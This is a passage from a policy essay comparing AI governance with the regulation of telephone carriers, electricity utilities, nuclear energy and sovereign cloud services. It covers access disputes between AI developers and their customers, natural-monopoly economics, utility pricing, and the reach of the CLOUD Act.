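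A caller in Lyon could reach a number in Osaka even though the call passed through two monopolies under two legal systems. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which began in 1865 as a telegraph body, gave national administrations a place to agree on how to connect such calls. Its committees set standards for the signals between exchanges, line quality and country codes. Many of these standards were only recommendations, but an administration that ignored them risked cutting its callers off from other countries.

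The operators also had to divide the money. Two countries agreed on an "accounting rate" for each minute of calls between them and usually split it in half. Suppose the rate was $1, and callers in country A made 10 million minutes of calls to country B, while callers in B made 4 million minutes of calls to A. A's operator would owe B's operator 50 cents for each of the 6 million extra minutes, or $3 million. Each operator chose what to charge its own callers.

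No state had to give up control of its network. ITU treaties let a member stop calls that it considered dangerous to its security or contrary to its laws, or suspend international service altogether. No world telephone company existed, and no authority above the states could force a call through.

Callers paid heavily for this arrangement. When commercial service between New York and London opened by radio in 1927, a three-minute call cost $75. Technology brought the price down, but accounting rates stayed far above the cost of carrying a call, because a monopoly that received more calls than it sent earned more when rates were high. By the mid-1990s American carriers were paying foreign operators over $5 billion a year more than they received. In 1997 the United States changed this worldwide price system by regulating its own carriers. The FCC limited what they could pay foreign operators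 to between 15 and 23 cents a minute, depending mainly on the other country's income.

The operators of regional AGI systems could follow telephone companies in agreeing on message formats and paying one another for computing, although a country's only operator might overcharge foreigners, as telephone monopolies did. They would have less incentive to connect, however, because an AI system can answer most questions by itself, while a telephone network can't provide international calls without a connection abroad.

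A telephone call is also much simpler to hand over than a task. The exchanges in Lyon and Osaka only had to carry sound, whatever the callers discussed. If an agent in Munich asked a system in Shanghai to analyse staff records, that system would have to interpret the request, decide whether local law allowed it and do the work well. Common standards would allow the request to be delivered but would not resolve any of these issues.

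### Should AI companies have to serve their competitors?

The telephone precedent applies more directly within one country. Many software companies build products on a frontier model they access through a programming interface, and the model's developer often sells competing products. In testimony, Ramzanali asked Congress to consider barring developers from discriminating unreasonably between similar customers in price, speed or quality of service.

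The main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool ran on several companies' models. In spring 2025 the press reported that OpenAI was about to buy it for $3 billion. Anthropic, which had recently launched its own coding tool, then cut most of Windsurf's direct access to the Claude 3 models with less than a week's notice. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity. Windsurf replied that it had always been willing to pay for that capacity.

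OpenAI never completed its purchase of Windsurf. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders, and another start-up bought the rest of the company. Windsurf lost some frustrated users during the dispute, but it could offer them Google's Gemini at a discount, and by November 2025 its default model was again based on Claude. The case therefore shows that a developer can harm a customer suddenly and for competitive reasons, but not that it can destroy one.

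The main dispute is over whether customers can go elsewhere. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had almost 90 per cent of the business market for models at the end of 2025, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), and all three restrict the use of their models to build competing ones. Anthropic also restricts their use to build competing products. According to the article, however, cutting off a customer may not work while the three companies have similar models and Chinese open-weight models are cheap. An investor quoted in the article estimates that a start-up seeking his firm's money has an "80% chance" of using a Chinese open-weight model.

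Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, are less reassured by open models, because whoever runs them still needs chips and cloud services from a few suppliers. Ramzanali and Rajan add that even a lead of a few months can do damage, through a "serial monopoly" in which each new leader exploits its position until the next one overtakes it. Such harm is plausible for a start-up whose customers insist on the best coding model, but much less so for one that needs only adequate email summaries. The argument for a duty to serve would be stronger if governments blocked Chinese open models, because that would remove the cheapest alternative.

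Existing law offers little protection to businesses that depend on AI providers. American courts often let even a monopolist refuse to deal with a competitor. European rules on switching between cloud services help customers who leave a provider but not those whom a provider drops (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). The European Union's Digital Markets Act restricts how large platforms treat the businesses that depend on them, but the European Commission decided not to extend it to generative AI, according to *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026).

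Ramzanali and Rajan have drafted a law modelled on the non-discrimination section of the 1934 Act. It would bar developers from favouring companies they own or invest in when computing capacity is short, charging customers for switching to another model, or using a customer's private business information to compete with that customer. Developers would also have to publish their prices and their reasons for denying service. They could still charge more for faster service.

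Most of the arguments would be about what "similarly situated customers" means. Ramzanali and Rajan believe their rule would have protected Windsurf, but Anthropic could have replied that a company about to join OpenAI was in a different position from an independent one. Windsurf might, for instance, have let OpenAI collect Claude's answers and train on them.

A dispute in August 2026 would have been a harder test. OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had just bought. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* gave as the reason that Elon Musk's businesses had broken earlier contracts, and cited his admission under oath that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had violated OpenAI's terms. A supplier can reasonably refuse a customer that has broken past contracts, but OpenAI was also refusing a direct competitor, and a regulator would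 have had to decide how much each motive mattered. The companies settled the matter themselves, and by early December they had a new agreement that kept OpenAI's models in the tool, now called Grok Build, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*.

The draft would limit companies' power to choose customers much more than it would limit the state's. It exempts foreign adversaries, entities on sanctions and export-control lists, and anything a developer does in good faith to obey the law. It would not have stopped the June 2026 licence order against Anthropic. A developer would have to serve its domestic rivals, but officials could still decide which foreign customers are denied access.

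### A carrier transmits, but a model decides

The most serious weakness in the comparison is that telephone networks are what Lawrence calls "passive pipes", whereas a model produces the content itself. A telephone company could carry every conversation because it had no part in what people said. If a model answered every request, its developer would be helping some users write malware or plan a poisoning.

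A non-discrimination rule can avoid part of this problem if it requires developers to treat customers equally but lets them decide which kinds of request to refuse. A developer that refuses to explain nerve agents to anyone would comply. Ramzanali and Rajan's draft works this way, and also lets developers act against fraud, crime and security threats. A stricter form of common carriage that required developers to accept every lawful use could have obliged Anthropic to accept the military and surveillance uses that it refused the Pentagon, provided they were legal.

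Some safety decisions depend on who the customer is. A developer might give its strongest hacking tools only to security firms it has vetted. If the developer turned away a firm that competed with its own security product, the two could disagree about whether the refusal was caution or unfair exclusion.

AT&T's warning about damage to the network raised the same difficulty. The FCC eventually dealt with it by setting technical standards that let manufacturers show their equipment was safe without AT&T's approval. Regulators could similarly publish the conditions for access to dangerous AI abilities and let an independent body check who meets them. But predicting what a customer will do with a capable model is much harder than measuring the voltage a device puts on a telephone line. Developers would therefore need more room for judgement than AT&T did, and some would use it against competitors.

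Regulation could also make models less safe. The Civitas Institute, which uses Western Union's long dominance to argue for competition, warns that heavy rules could lock in inferior designs and testing methods. A narrow duty not to discriminate carries less of this risk than rules about how to build a model, because developers still choose the design.

### Lawful intercept and Salt Typhoon

Telephone companies don't choose which calls to carry, but they help the state listen to some of them. In the United States, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires carriers to design their networks to allow authorised wiretaps. When a carrier receives a valid order, it enters the target's number in a special system. The network then copies the target's calls, or details such as the numbers dialled, and delivers them to the law enforcement agency.

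Lawrence's essay, written for a symposium in early 2024, treats this as a success. The three main mobile companies together handled thousands of requests a day from law-enforcement agencies, which suggests that a state can get access without merging an industry into one company. Later that year, the press revealed that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had broken into American carriers.

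According to Ramzanali's testimony, the group breached at least eight carriers, starting in 2021. It reached the systems that carriers use to fulfil intercept requests, and could locate users and intercept the calls and texts of prominent people, including Donald Trump, JD Vance and Kamala Harris during the 2024 election campaign. The intruders used mostly ordinary methods, including stolen passwords and known flaws in equipment that the carriers had not patched. An FBI official said in February 2026 that the threat was still "very, very much ongoing".

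Poor security, rather than a wiretap system, let the Salt Typhoon intruders in. But the case shows how much more intruders can gain once inside, because a system built to find and copy particular people's calls is also useful to a foreign spy. An earlier case in Greece is stronger evidence against building in such systems. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders secretly switched on the intercept software in Vodafone's Greek network and tapped about 100 telephones, including the prime minister's. Vodafone's equipment supplier had included the software even though Vodafone was not using it for wiretaps.

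The US government's response has been inconsistent. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that carriers must secure their networks against intruders, and proposed requiring them to have plans for managing the risk. That November, under a new chairman, it reversed the ruling and relied on the carriers' voluntary promises, though carriers still had to build wiretap access into their networks.

A government that wanted similar access to AI could require developers to build a way for officials to search users' conversations. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their finances and their unfinished work, and companies paste in source code, so one breach could reveal more than years of telephone records would. Access that let officials change a model's behaviour would be more dangerous, because an intruder could use it to alter the answers millions of people receive. Developers could reduce the damage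 from a break-in by having staff carry out each order by hand and by keeping fewer records, but this would also make the system slower and less useful to investigators.

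## What do electricity and nuclear power teach about owning or regulating AI?

Telephone regulators dealt mainly with who could get service and on what terms. Electricity regulators also decide how much companies may earn, and in Britain and France the state took over the industry. Nuclear energy in the United States began as a government monopoly because it came out of a weapons programme. These methods relied on physical facts about power stations and uranium, and only some of those facts have a counterpart in AI.

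### Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

Let C(q) be the cost of producing a quantity q. A market is a natural monopoly if, however two firms might divide the output between them,

C(q<sub>1</sub> + q<sub>2</sub>) < C(q<sub>1</sub>) + C(q<sub>2</sub>).

Suppose it costs $50 million to run electric wires through a town and $100 to connect each household. One company could serve 10,000 households for $51 million. Two companies with 5,000 households each would spend $101 million in total, because each would need its own wires along every street.

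Frontier AI has a similar cost structure, since training is a large fixed cost and answering each question is cheap. Vipra and Korinek (2023) concluded in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly. Having a single producer would avoid paying for much the same training twice, but that producer could overcharge.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reject that conclusion. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion, the cost of serving OpenAI's users at around $5 billion, and the company's 2025 revenue at over $13 billion. On those figures, one firm could serve the market for $6 billion, and two firms sharing the same customers would spend $7 billion. AI therefore technically passes the test for a natural monopoly, but a second firm adds only a sixth to the total cost, whereas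 a second firm in the town nearly doubles it. Revenue of $13 billion can easily cover the extra $1 billion.

Goldstein and Salib also compare AI to a ping-pong ball factory. Once the factory is running at full capacity, a second firm can add capacity as cheaply as the first can. The same is true of data centres but not of training, because a developer can copy its weights to a new data centre for almost nothing.

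Goldstein and Salib's better argument is that followers can catch up cheaply. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. In late 2024 DeepSeek trained a much better model, V3, for just over $5 million, not counting the research behind it. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that training costs for a given level of performance halve every eight months. If railway track had become cheaper at that rate, a second railway could have undercut the first within a few years.

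But the cost of staying at the frontier is rising. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. A scenario analysis, *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), forecasts that the cost will rise from $1.5 billion in 2026 to $18 billion in 2030, or $38 billion if memory chips stay scarce. The frontier could therefore become a natural monopoly while the market just behind it stays competitive. How much this matters depends on how many customers need the best model.

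So far the market has supported several developers. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), the number of companies developing language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The number offering the best quality at some price rose from two to eight in about three years, and companies tended to hold that position for only a few months. The OECD still calls the market "highly oligopolistic".

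Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of the market and adding the squares. A market with a single supplier scores 10,000, and US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates a score of about 1,150 for the use of frontier models, roughly what nine firms of equal size would produce. But the data come from one platform that passes requests to many models, so its customers can switch easily. *After the AI Crash* (2026), from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, puts Anthropic's share of revenue at 40 per cent, OpenAI's at 27 and Google's at 21. Those three shares alone produce a score of 2,770.

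The competing models also differ from one another. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, found that developers improve fastest where they trail their rivals but keep some distinctive strengths. Some of the duplicated spending therefore buys variety, which the formula leaves out because it is based on the assumption that both firms make the same product.

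Vipra and Korinek have shifted their emphasis. Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, report "fierce competition among the leading players", though they still think economies of scale may concentrate the market. Automated research by the leader could also concentrate it.

### How a regulator sets an electricity price

American states usually give an electricity company a local monopoly. In exchange, the company must serve everyone in its area and let a public utility commission control its prices. The commission first works out how much revenue the company needs:

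required revenue = operating cost + depreciation + (allowed return × asset base)

Operating cost covers fuel, wages and repairs. Depreciation spreads the cost of a long-lasting asset over its years of use. The asset base is the money investors have put in and not yet recovered, and the allowed return is what they earn on it. The commission can leave out spending that was unreasonable given what the company knew at the time.

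Suppose a power plant costs $10 billion, lasts 40 years and has operating costs of $0.5 billion a year, and the regulator allows a return of 8 per cent. Depreciation is $10 billion divided by 40, or $0.25 billion a year. The return is 8 per cent of $10 billion, or $0.8 billion. With operating costs included, the company needs $1.55 billion in the first year. The regulator divides this total by the amount of electricity the company sells, a step that an article in American Affairs calls "one big division problem". If the plant sells 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, the price is about 19 cents per kilowatt-hour.

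If an AI model also costs $10 billion, with the same return and operating cost, but is useful for only one year, its owner has to recover the whole $10 billion in that year. The required revenue is then $11.3 billion, more than seven times as much as for the plant. The following year, the company has to pay for a new model.

| Asset costing $10 billion | Assumed useful life | Depreciation per year | Required revenue in the first year |
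| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power plant | 40 years | $0.25 billion | $1.55 billion |
| Power plant | 30 years | $0.33 billion | $1.63 billion |
| AI model | 1 year | $10 billion | $11.3 billion |
| AI model | 2 years | $5 billion | $6.3 billion |
| AI model | 3 years | $3.33 billion | $4.63 billion |
| AI model | 5 years | $2 billion | $3.3 billion |

Misjudging the plant's lifespan by ten years changes the first bill by about 5 per cent, but assuming that the AI model will last two years instead of one lowers the bill by 44 per cent.

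Misjudging the model's useful life in either direction would be costly. Suppose the regulator assumes three years, but a rival makes the model obsolete after one, when the company has recovered only a third of the $10 billion. The regulator must either charge customers for a model they no longer want or leave the loss with investors, who will then demand a higher return next time. If the regulator assumes one year and the model lasts three, the first year's customers pay the full $10 billion for a model that later customers also use.

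Nobody knows a model's useful life in advance, and it can be hard to say afterwards when it ended. A model that is no longer the best may still sell at a lower price, and its developer may use it as the starting point for the next one. An accountant would then have to decide how much of the original $10 billion to charge to the successor.

The regulator would also have to forecast sales. The OECD notes that an agent can use orders of magnitude more computing per task than a chatbot. Demand could therefore multiply within a year. If customers used twice as much as the regulator expected, they would pay the fixed costs twice over.

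### Why regulated companies spend too much

In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that this kind of regulation can reward waste. Suppose a company can raise money at 6 per cent and the regulator lets it earn 8 per cent on its assets. Every extra $1 billion of assets earns its shareholders $20 million a year above the cost of raising the money. The company earns nothing extra on fuel or wages, so it has a reason to choose an expensive machine even when hiring a few more workers would be cheaper. Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive policy group in Washington, says investor-owned utilities have an incentive to "overbuild, overpay, and resist planning reforms".

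An AI company under the same rule would have a reason to prefer larger training runs to cheaper methods, at least if the regulator counted the runs as capital. In the worked example, the power plant and the model would each earn their owners an extra $200 million in the first year. But keeping $10 billion of models in the asset base would require a new model every year, which customers would have to pay for. The rule would also reward companies for building more powerful systems, which is a reason for anyone worried about an AI race to be wary of it. But if the allowed return were too low for such a risky business, the company would invest too little.

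Britain used a different rule for the electricity networks it privatised in 1990. The regulator let prices rise by inflation minus a fixed percentage, called X, and reviewed the limit every few years. A company that cut its costs faster than expected kept the savings until the next review, so it had less reason to overspend. For AI, X would be hard to choose. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. Setting X at 3 per cent would have had no effect, while 50 per cent would have matched the market but could bankrupt a company if technical progress slowed.

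### Proposals to regulate AI as a utility

In *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman and Narechania propose several measures from utility law. One is a duty to treat customers equally, as telephone companies had to, which regulators sometimes combine with direct control of prices. Although they oppose monopoly, they also propose limiting new entrants. They think this might prevent the kind of waste once seen in American railways, which spent heavily on competing lines and then went bankrupt or merged.

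Other supporters of utility regulation put less weight on prices. *After the AI Crash* lists rate-of-return regulation among the traditional tools, but for models it recommends starting with non-discrimination rules and rules that make different companies' systems work together. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* opens with the danger that models could help people make biological weapons. Price limits would not reduce that danger and might increase it by making models cheaper to use.

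Goldstein and Salib think utility regulation would be "a disaster for AI". A regulator who approves investments has to predict which ones will work, and even leading researchers disagree about that. They would rather let many companies make large bets and keep high profits for the few months before cheaper rivals catch up. Even if AI became a natural monopoly, they would have the government do nothing at first, because they think innovation is worth more than the duplicated spending.

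Vipra and Korinek seem right about prices for now. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (pieces of text) for its o3 model, then $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 a few months later. American utility commissions often take most of a year to settle a contested price, so a ruling on o3 might have come after GPT-5 replaced it. The case for leaving prices unregulated would be much weaker if the leading company moved far ahead of its rivals and customers could not switch. Even then, Vipra and Korinek warn, a regulator would struggle to find out the company's true costs. They mention an alternative in which the monopolist proposes prices and the regulator approves or rejects them.

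The pricing formula suits data centres better than models, because buildings and power connections last for decades and chips for several years. A government could also own some of the computers and leave the models to private companies. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal call for publicly owned cloud services and models alongside regulated private ones. *After the AI Crash* suggests that governments could buy unwanted data centres cheaply after a crash and run them as a public cloud. It cites the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal body set up in the 1930s that still sells electricity.

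American utility commissions already have some power over AI because data centres need electricity, though they have no authority over what the models do. If a company builds a 40-year power plant for a data centre that closes after five years, $8.75 billion of the plant's cost would still be unpaid on the figures above, and other customers could end up paying it. Glosser (2026), in *How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment*, reports that 27 states had bills pending in early 2026 on large electricity users such as data centres. Idaho's law, due to take effect in July 2026, requires any new user above 50 megawatts to pay its full share of the new infrastructure and provide financial security in case it leaves. CSMaP's *The Hidden Regulators*, based partly on interviews with commissioners and their staff in 12 states, finds that commissions can influence where,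 how and whether companies build data centres.

### Why Britain and France changed owners

Before the Second World War, Britain had about 600 local electricity suppliers, some private and some run by town councils, with a confusing mix of voltages and prices. A public board had already built a national grid to link the larger power stations. The Labour government's Electricity Act of 1947 merged the suppliers, and the state took them over in April 1948. The government wanted uniform standards, bigger power stations and more investment than small suppliers could afford. Labour also believed the public should own basic industries.

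In 1989 Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government passed a law to privatise electricity, and the state sold most of the industry in 1990 and 1991. The government expected private owners to run it more efficiently, and it also wanted competition and the money from the sale. The way it split the industry followed the natural-monopoly test. Power stations could compete with one another, while the wires remained monopolies with regulated prices. Investors did not want the nuclear stations, because nobody knew how much it would cost to dismantle them. The state kept them all until 1996, when it sold the newer ones.

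France created Électricité de France (EDF) in April 1946 from more than a thousand private companies. The country needed to rebuild after the war, and the Resistance had called for public ownership of energy. In 1974, after oil prices rose steeply, the government decided to build nuclear reactors on a large scale. EDF could build dozens of them to a few standard designs because it had state backing and a guaranteed market.

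European rules later opened the French market to competitors. The government turned EDF into a company with shares in 2004 and sold about 15 per cent of it the next year, largely to raise money. In 2022 corrosion problems shut many of its reactors. The government also made EDF sell more electricity to its competitors at a low price, to protect households from soaring bills. EDF lost €17.9 billion that year. The state, which already owned 84 per cent, bought the rest for €9.7 billion, completing the takeover in June 2023. It wanted full control of a company that would have to build a new generation of reactors.

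Investors who had paid at least €32 a share in 2005 received €12. Private investors in a partly state-owned AI company would face a similar risk, since a government that wanted cheap AI for voters could make the company sell at a loss.

American electricity companies stayed mostly private, partly because their owners accepted regulation. The utility magnate Samuel Insull wrote in 1910 that "the obligations of monopoly must be accepted" to stop cities from taking the companies over (Phenomenal World, 2026). AI companies that ask for federal regulation today may be making a similar calculation.

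The reasons for nationalising electricity in the 1940s do not apply well to AI today. Frontier AI has a few large developers instead of hundreds of small ones, and those developers have had little trouble raising money. The five largest US technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to the OECD, and forecasters expected $660 billion in 2026. France's reason for nationalising in 2023 is more relevant, and resembles Schneier and Sanders's case for taking over AI companies that investors abandon.

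### The government monopoly on atomic energy

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government a monopoly on fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and on the plants that made it. A new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the Manhattan Project's laboratories and factories in January 1947. The Act made information about weapons and fissile material secret from the moment anyone produced it, even in a private laboratory. It also ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain and Canada, America's wartime partners.

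The monopoly gave civilians control of the weapons programme but did not stop other countries from building nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies, and Britain tested its own in 1952. A government that took over its country's AI companies would likewise have no direct power over foreign ones.

By 1954 Congress wanted commercial nuclear power and feared that other countries would develop it first. A new Act let private companies own reactors under licence from the Atomic Energy Commission, though the government continued to own the fuel until 1964. Companies still hesitated, because a serious accident could bankrupt them. In 1957 Congress limited their liability and promised up to $500 million in public compensation for each accident. The public therefore carried much of the risk of privately owned reactors from the start.

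The 1954 Act also gave the commission the conflicting jobs of encouraging companies to build reactors and judging whether the reactors were safe. Critics accused it of playing down its own scientists' doubts, especially about the emergency systems for cooling an overheating reactor. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave its safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Research and weapons went to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

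This lesson applies directly to AI because it concerns institutions, not physics. Congress took 20 years to separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. The US Commerce Department, which issued the June 2026 licence order against Anthropic, is also responsible for promoting American AI exports. A government that ran its own AGI project would have an even sharper conflict of interest. Hastings-Woodhouse's board with a legal veto would be one remedy.

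### Copying weights and counting uranium

Inspectors can weigh fissile material to check whether any is missing. Copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged, so a company may not notice the theft. A state monopoly on weights would therefore depend on preventing even one copy from being stolen.

Chips are a closer match for uranium because officials can count them, which is one reason for proposals for an international AI inspectorate modelled on nuclear safeguards. Their supply chain is highly concentrated. On the scale that runs to 10,000, Akimitsu scores advanced chip packaging at 8,100 and the machines that print the most advanced circuits at the full 10,000. Many of these suppliers are abroad, so ordinary competition law can do little about them, and governments use export controls and subsidies instead.

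But companies use the same chips for weather forecasts and film effects as for frontier AI, and no single chip is dangerous, so officials would have to find out what thousands of them were doing together. A cap on chips would also need constant tightening, because the computing needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, whereas the amount of fissile material needed for a bomb is fixed mainly by physics.

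## How is cloud computing divided by country, and could AI be divided the same way?

Cloud companies rent out storage and processing over the internet, so a hospital in Lyon might keep its records in Dublin and use software written in Seattle. Governments that want control over such a service have to decide which parts of it must be local. They face the same decision about AI, since most large models run in the cloud. In Europe the issue is mainly about American companies, which receive an estimated 83 per cent of the continent's spending on business software and cloud services, according to Journal du Net's *Comparatif : que valent les clouds dits souverains des hyperscalers ?* (2026).

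### Five conditions of regional control

A cloud service is fully regional if it meets five conditions:

1. Data: customers' files, and records about them such as account permissions, stay in the region.
2. Keys: the customer, or someone else in the region, holds the encryption keys that make the files readable.
3. Operators: the people who run the machines live in the region and work for a company there.
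4. Updates: people in the region decide what new software goes onto the machines, and could maintain it without the foreign supplier.
5. Courts: no foreign court or government can give orders to the company that owns the service.

Suppose a French town hall rents space in an American company's data centre near Paris. The residents' tax records never leave France, so the service meets the data condition. But if the company holds the encryption keys, an engineer in Seattle with remote access could read the records. If the town hall holds the keys, stolen files are unreadable. But the software still has to decrypt a record to calculate a tax bill, so the keys protect stored data better than data in use. A software update could also create a new way to access the records or switch the service off, and a US court could order the parent company to hand over whatever it can reach.

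Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry on 10 June 2025. He said he could not guarantee that US authorities would never obtain French citizens' data from Microsoft's European data centres, but that this had never happened, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*.

### How far American law reaches

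In 2013 US investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and an appeals court agreed with the company in 2016. In March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is. The rule is now in the U.S. Code as *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* (2018).

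To read messages stored abroad under the CLOUD Act, officials need a court warrant based on probable cause that the messages contain evidence of a crime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*. The Act does not require providers to decrypt data, so a provider without the customer's keys may have only encrypted data to hand over.

Georgetown Law notes that the Act does not define "possession, custody, or control", so a court might have to decide whether an American parent company controls data that only its German subsidiary's staff can open. European ownership is not a complete defence either, because a US court can order a European provider's American subsidiary to disclose any data the subsidiary controls, including its parent's, according to Inside Privacy (2019), a law firm's blog.

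### Foreign technology with a local operator

A foreign cloud company generally cannot get the telecoms licence it would need to sell directly to customers in China, so it supplies its technology to a licensed Chinese company, which runs the service. Sinnet runs the Beijing data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and 21Vianet runs Microsoft's cloud in China. Customers sign up with the Chinese operator and need a separate account from the one they use elsewhere. In 2024 China began a pilot scheme that relaxed foreign-ownership limits for some data-centre businesses in a few cities and zones, but it kept the licensing system.

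This arrangement puts the data, the staff and the operating company under Chinese law, although the technology remains foreign. *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* (Nie, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025) reports that AWS has also complied with Chinese censorship requirements in order to sell there.

France has a similar structure, mainly to keep foreign governments away from French data. Its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards a security label called SecNumCloud. The current standard, *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022), limits shareholders from outside the European Union to 24 per cent of a provider individually and 39 per cent together. AWS, Microsoft and Google therefore cannot qualify themselves, but a French company that runs their software can.

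S3NS, which the French defence company Thales controls, runs Google's cloud technology in this way. It qualified for the SecNumCloud label in December 2025 and has access to Google's source code, according to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*. Bleu, a venture of Orange and Capgemini, plans to offer Microsoft's services. ActuIA's *Orange Business obtains SecNumCloud security visa for its Cloud Avenue SecNum offering* reported that Bleu expected approval in the first half of 2026. The label matters more now because a decree of April 2026 made it compulsory for cloud services that handle sensitive state data, according to Compare the Cloud's *OVHcloud Earns France's Top Security Certification for Its Public Cloud Platform*.

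### Europe's unfinished certificate

The European Union has tried to agree on a single cloud certificate, but EUISS, its foreign-policy research institute, reports that disagreements between member states over sovereignty have stalled it. A draft law of January 2026 would limit EU cybersecurity certificates to technical risks, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026). The cloud certificate was still not final in June.

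That month the European Commission moved the argument about ownership into another bill, the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), part of a wider package on technological sovereignty. The bill would sort cloud services for public bodies into four levels. The lowest normally requires the provider's equipment and its customers' data to be in the EU. The second also requires foreign-owned providers to prevent foreign governments from reading the data or disrupting the service. The third requires European ownership, except for companies from approved countries, and the fourth has no such exception.

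An American company cannot lawfully promise to refuse a valid American warrant, so to reach the second level it would presumably have to show that it is technically unable to comply. Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, expects that this level would still leave room for "sovereign clouds" involving large American companies, and that about 70 per cent of public-sector activity would need only the lowest level. The bill was still a proposal on 18 November 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026).

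The EU lets banks use foreign clouds but supervises the suppliers directly. Financial supervisors published a list of 19 critical suppliers in November 2025 under a regulation called DORA. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* names AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft among them. The supervisors decide whether a supplier is critical by considering how much damage its failure would do, how important its customers are, whether they use it for critical work, and how easily they could replace it. The supervisors can then inspect the supplier, recommend changes and fine it for withholding information. These powers may help prevent outages, but they cannot stop a US court from demanding data.

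### Amazon's European cloud

AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe* (2026) describes a service that is separate from Amazon's other clouds and could keep running indefinitely without a connection to the rest of the world. The table compares that description with the five conditions.

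| Condition | What Amazon offers | Does it meet the condition? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Customers can keep their content and metadata in the EU | Yes |
| Keys | Encryption tools that customers can manage | Yes, if customers keep control of the keys |
| Operators | EU residents only, with German operating companies | Yes |
| Updates | EU staff can reach a replica of the source code in exceptional cases | Partly, because they still depend on Amazon for new software |
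| Courts | German companies whose leaders are EU citizens | No, because Amazon.com owns the companies |

european.cloud (2026), a blog, concludes that the service offers no protection against the CLOUD Act. That may be too strong. Amazon says its virtual servers are built so that nobody, including its own employees, can access the data running on them. If that is right and the customer holds the keys, a warrant might produce little that investigators could read. The customer would then be relying on Amazon's engineering and on a court's reading of the word "control".

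The extra cost seems modest. *AWS European Sovereign Cloud (ESC)* (tecRacer, 2026) compared prices in the month of the launch and found the new cloud about 15 per cent more expensive than AWS's ordinary data centres in Frankfurt. One type of server cost €36.26, or $42.19, compared with $36.74 in Frankfurt. A quick check in the same blog found no such markup. Currency may explain the disagreement, because the euro prices are numerically close to Frankfurt's dollar prices and the difference appears only after conversion.

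The missing features were a bigger problem for AI. At launch the new cloud had no graphics processors, the chips that run most large models. Its service for hosted models offered only two, both Amazon's own, so customers could not get Claude, Mistral or Llama models. It also had no tools for fine-tuning. tecRacer expected Amazon to fill such gaps quickly.

Moving much of Europe's computing would cost far more. Slashdot's *US Tech Giants Warn Europe That Data Sovereignty Requirements Could Cost* (2026) reports that a study funded by CCIA Europe, a trade group whose members include Amazon and Google, put the cost of the proposed EU law at €115 billion over a decade, or €11.5 billion a year. The sponsors have an interest in a high figure, but even this one is only about 4 per cent of what the EU spends on American proprietary IT, which Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act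 in Depth* (2026) puts at €264 billion a year.

European-owned clouds avoid the problem of an American parent company, but they still depend on foreign hardware. When the Commission chose four cloud suppliers in April 2026, it graded them on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 meant a European supply chain from chips to software. According to The Brussels Times' *Cloud sovereignty in focus as EU firms face new procurement standards* (2026), three of the suppliers scored 3, and the group that uses S3NS scored 2.

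### Adding weights and post-training

Governments could apply the same rules to AI fairly easily if they only wanted models to run locally, but control of a hosted model depends on two further conditions:

6. Weights: an organisation in the region has a copy of the weights that it can run, and the legal right to run it.
7. Post-training: people in the region can change how the model behaves, including which requests it refuses.

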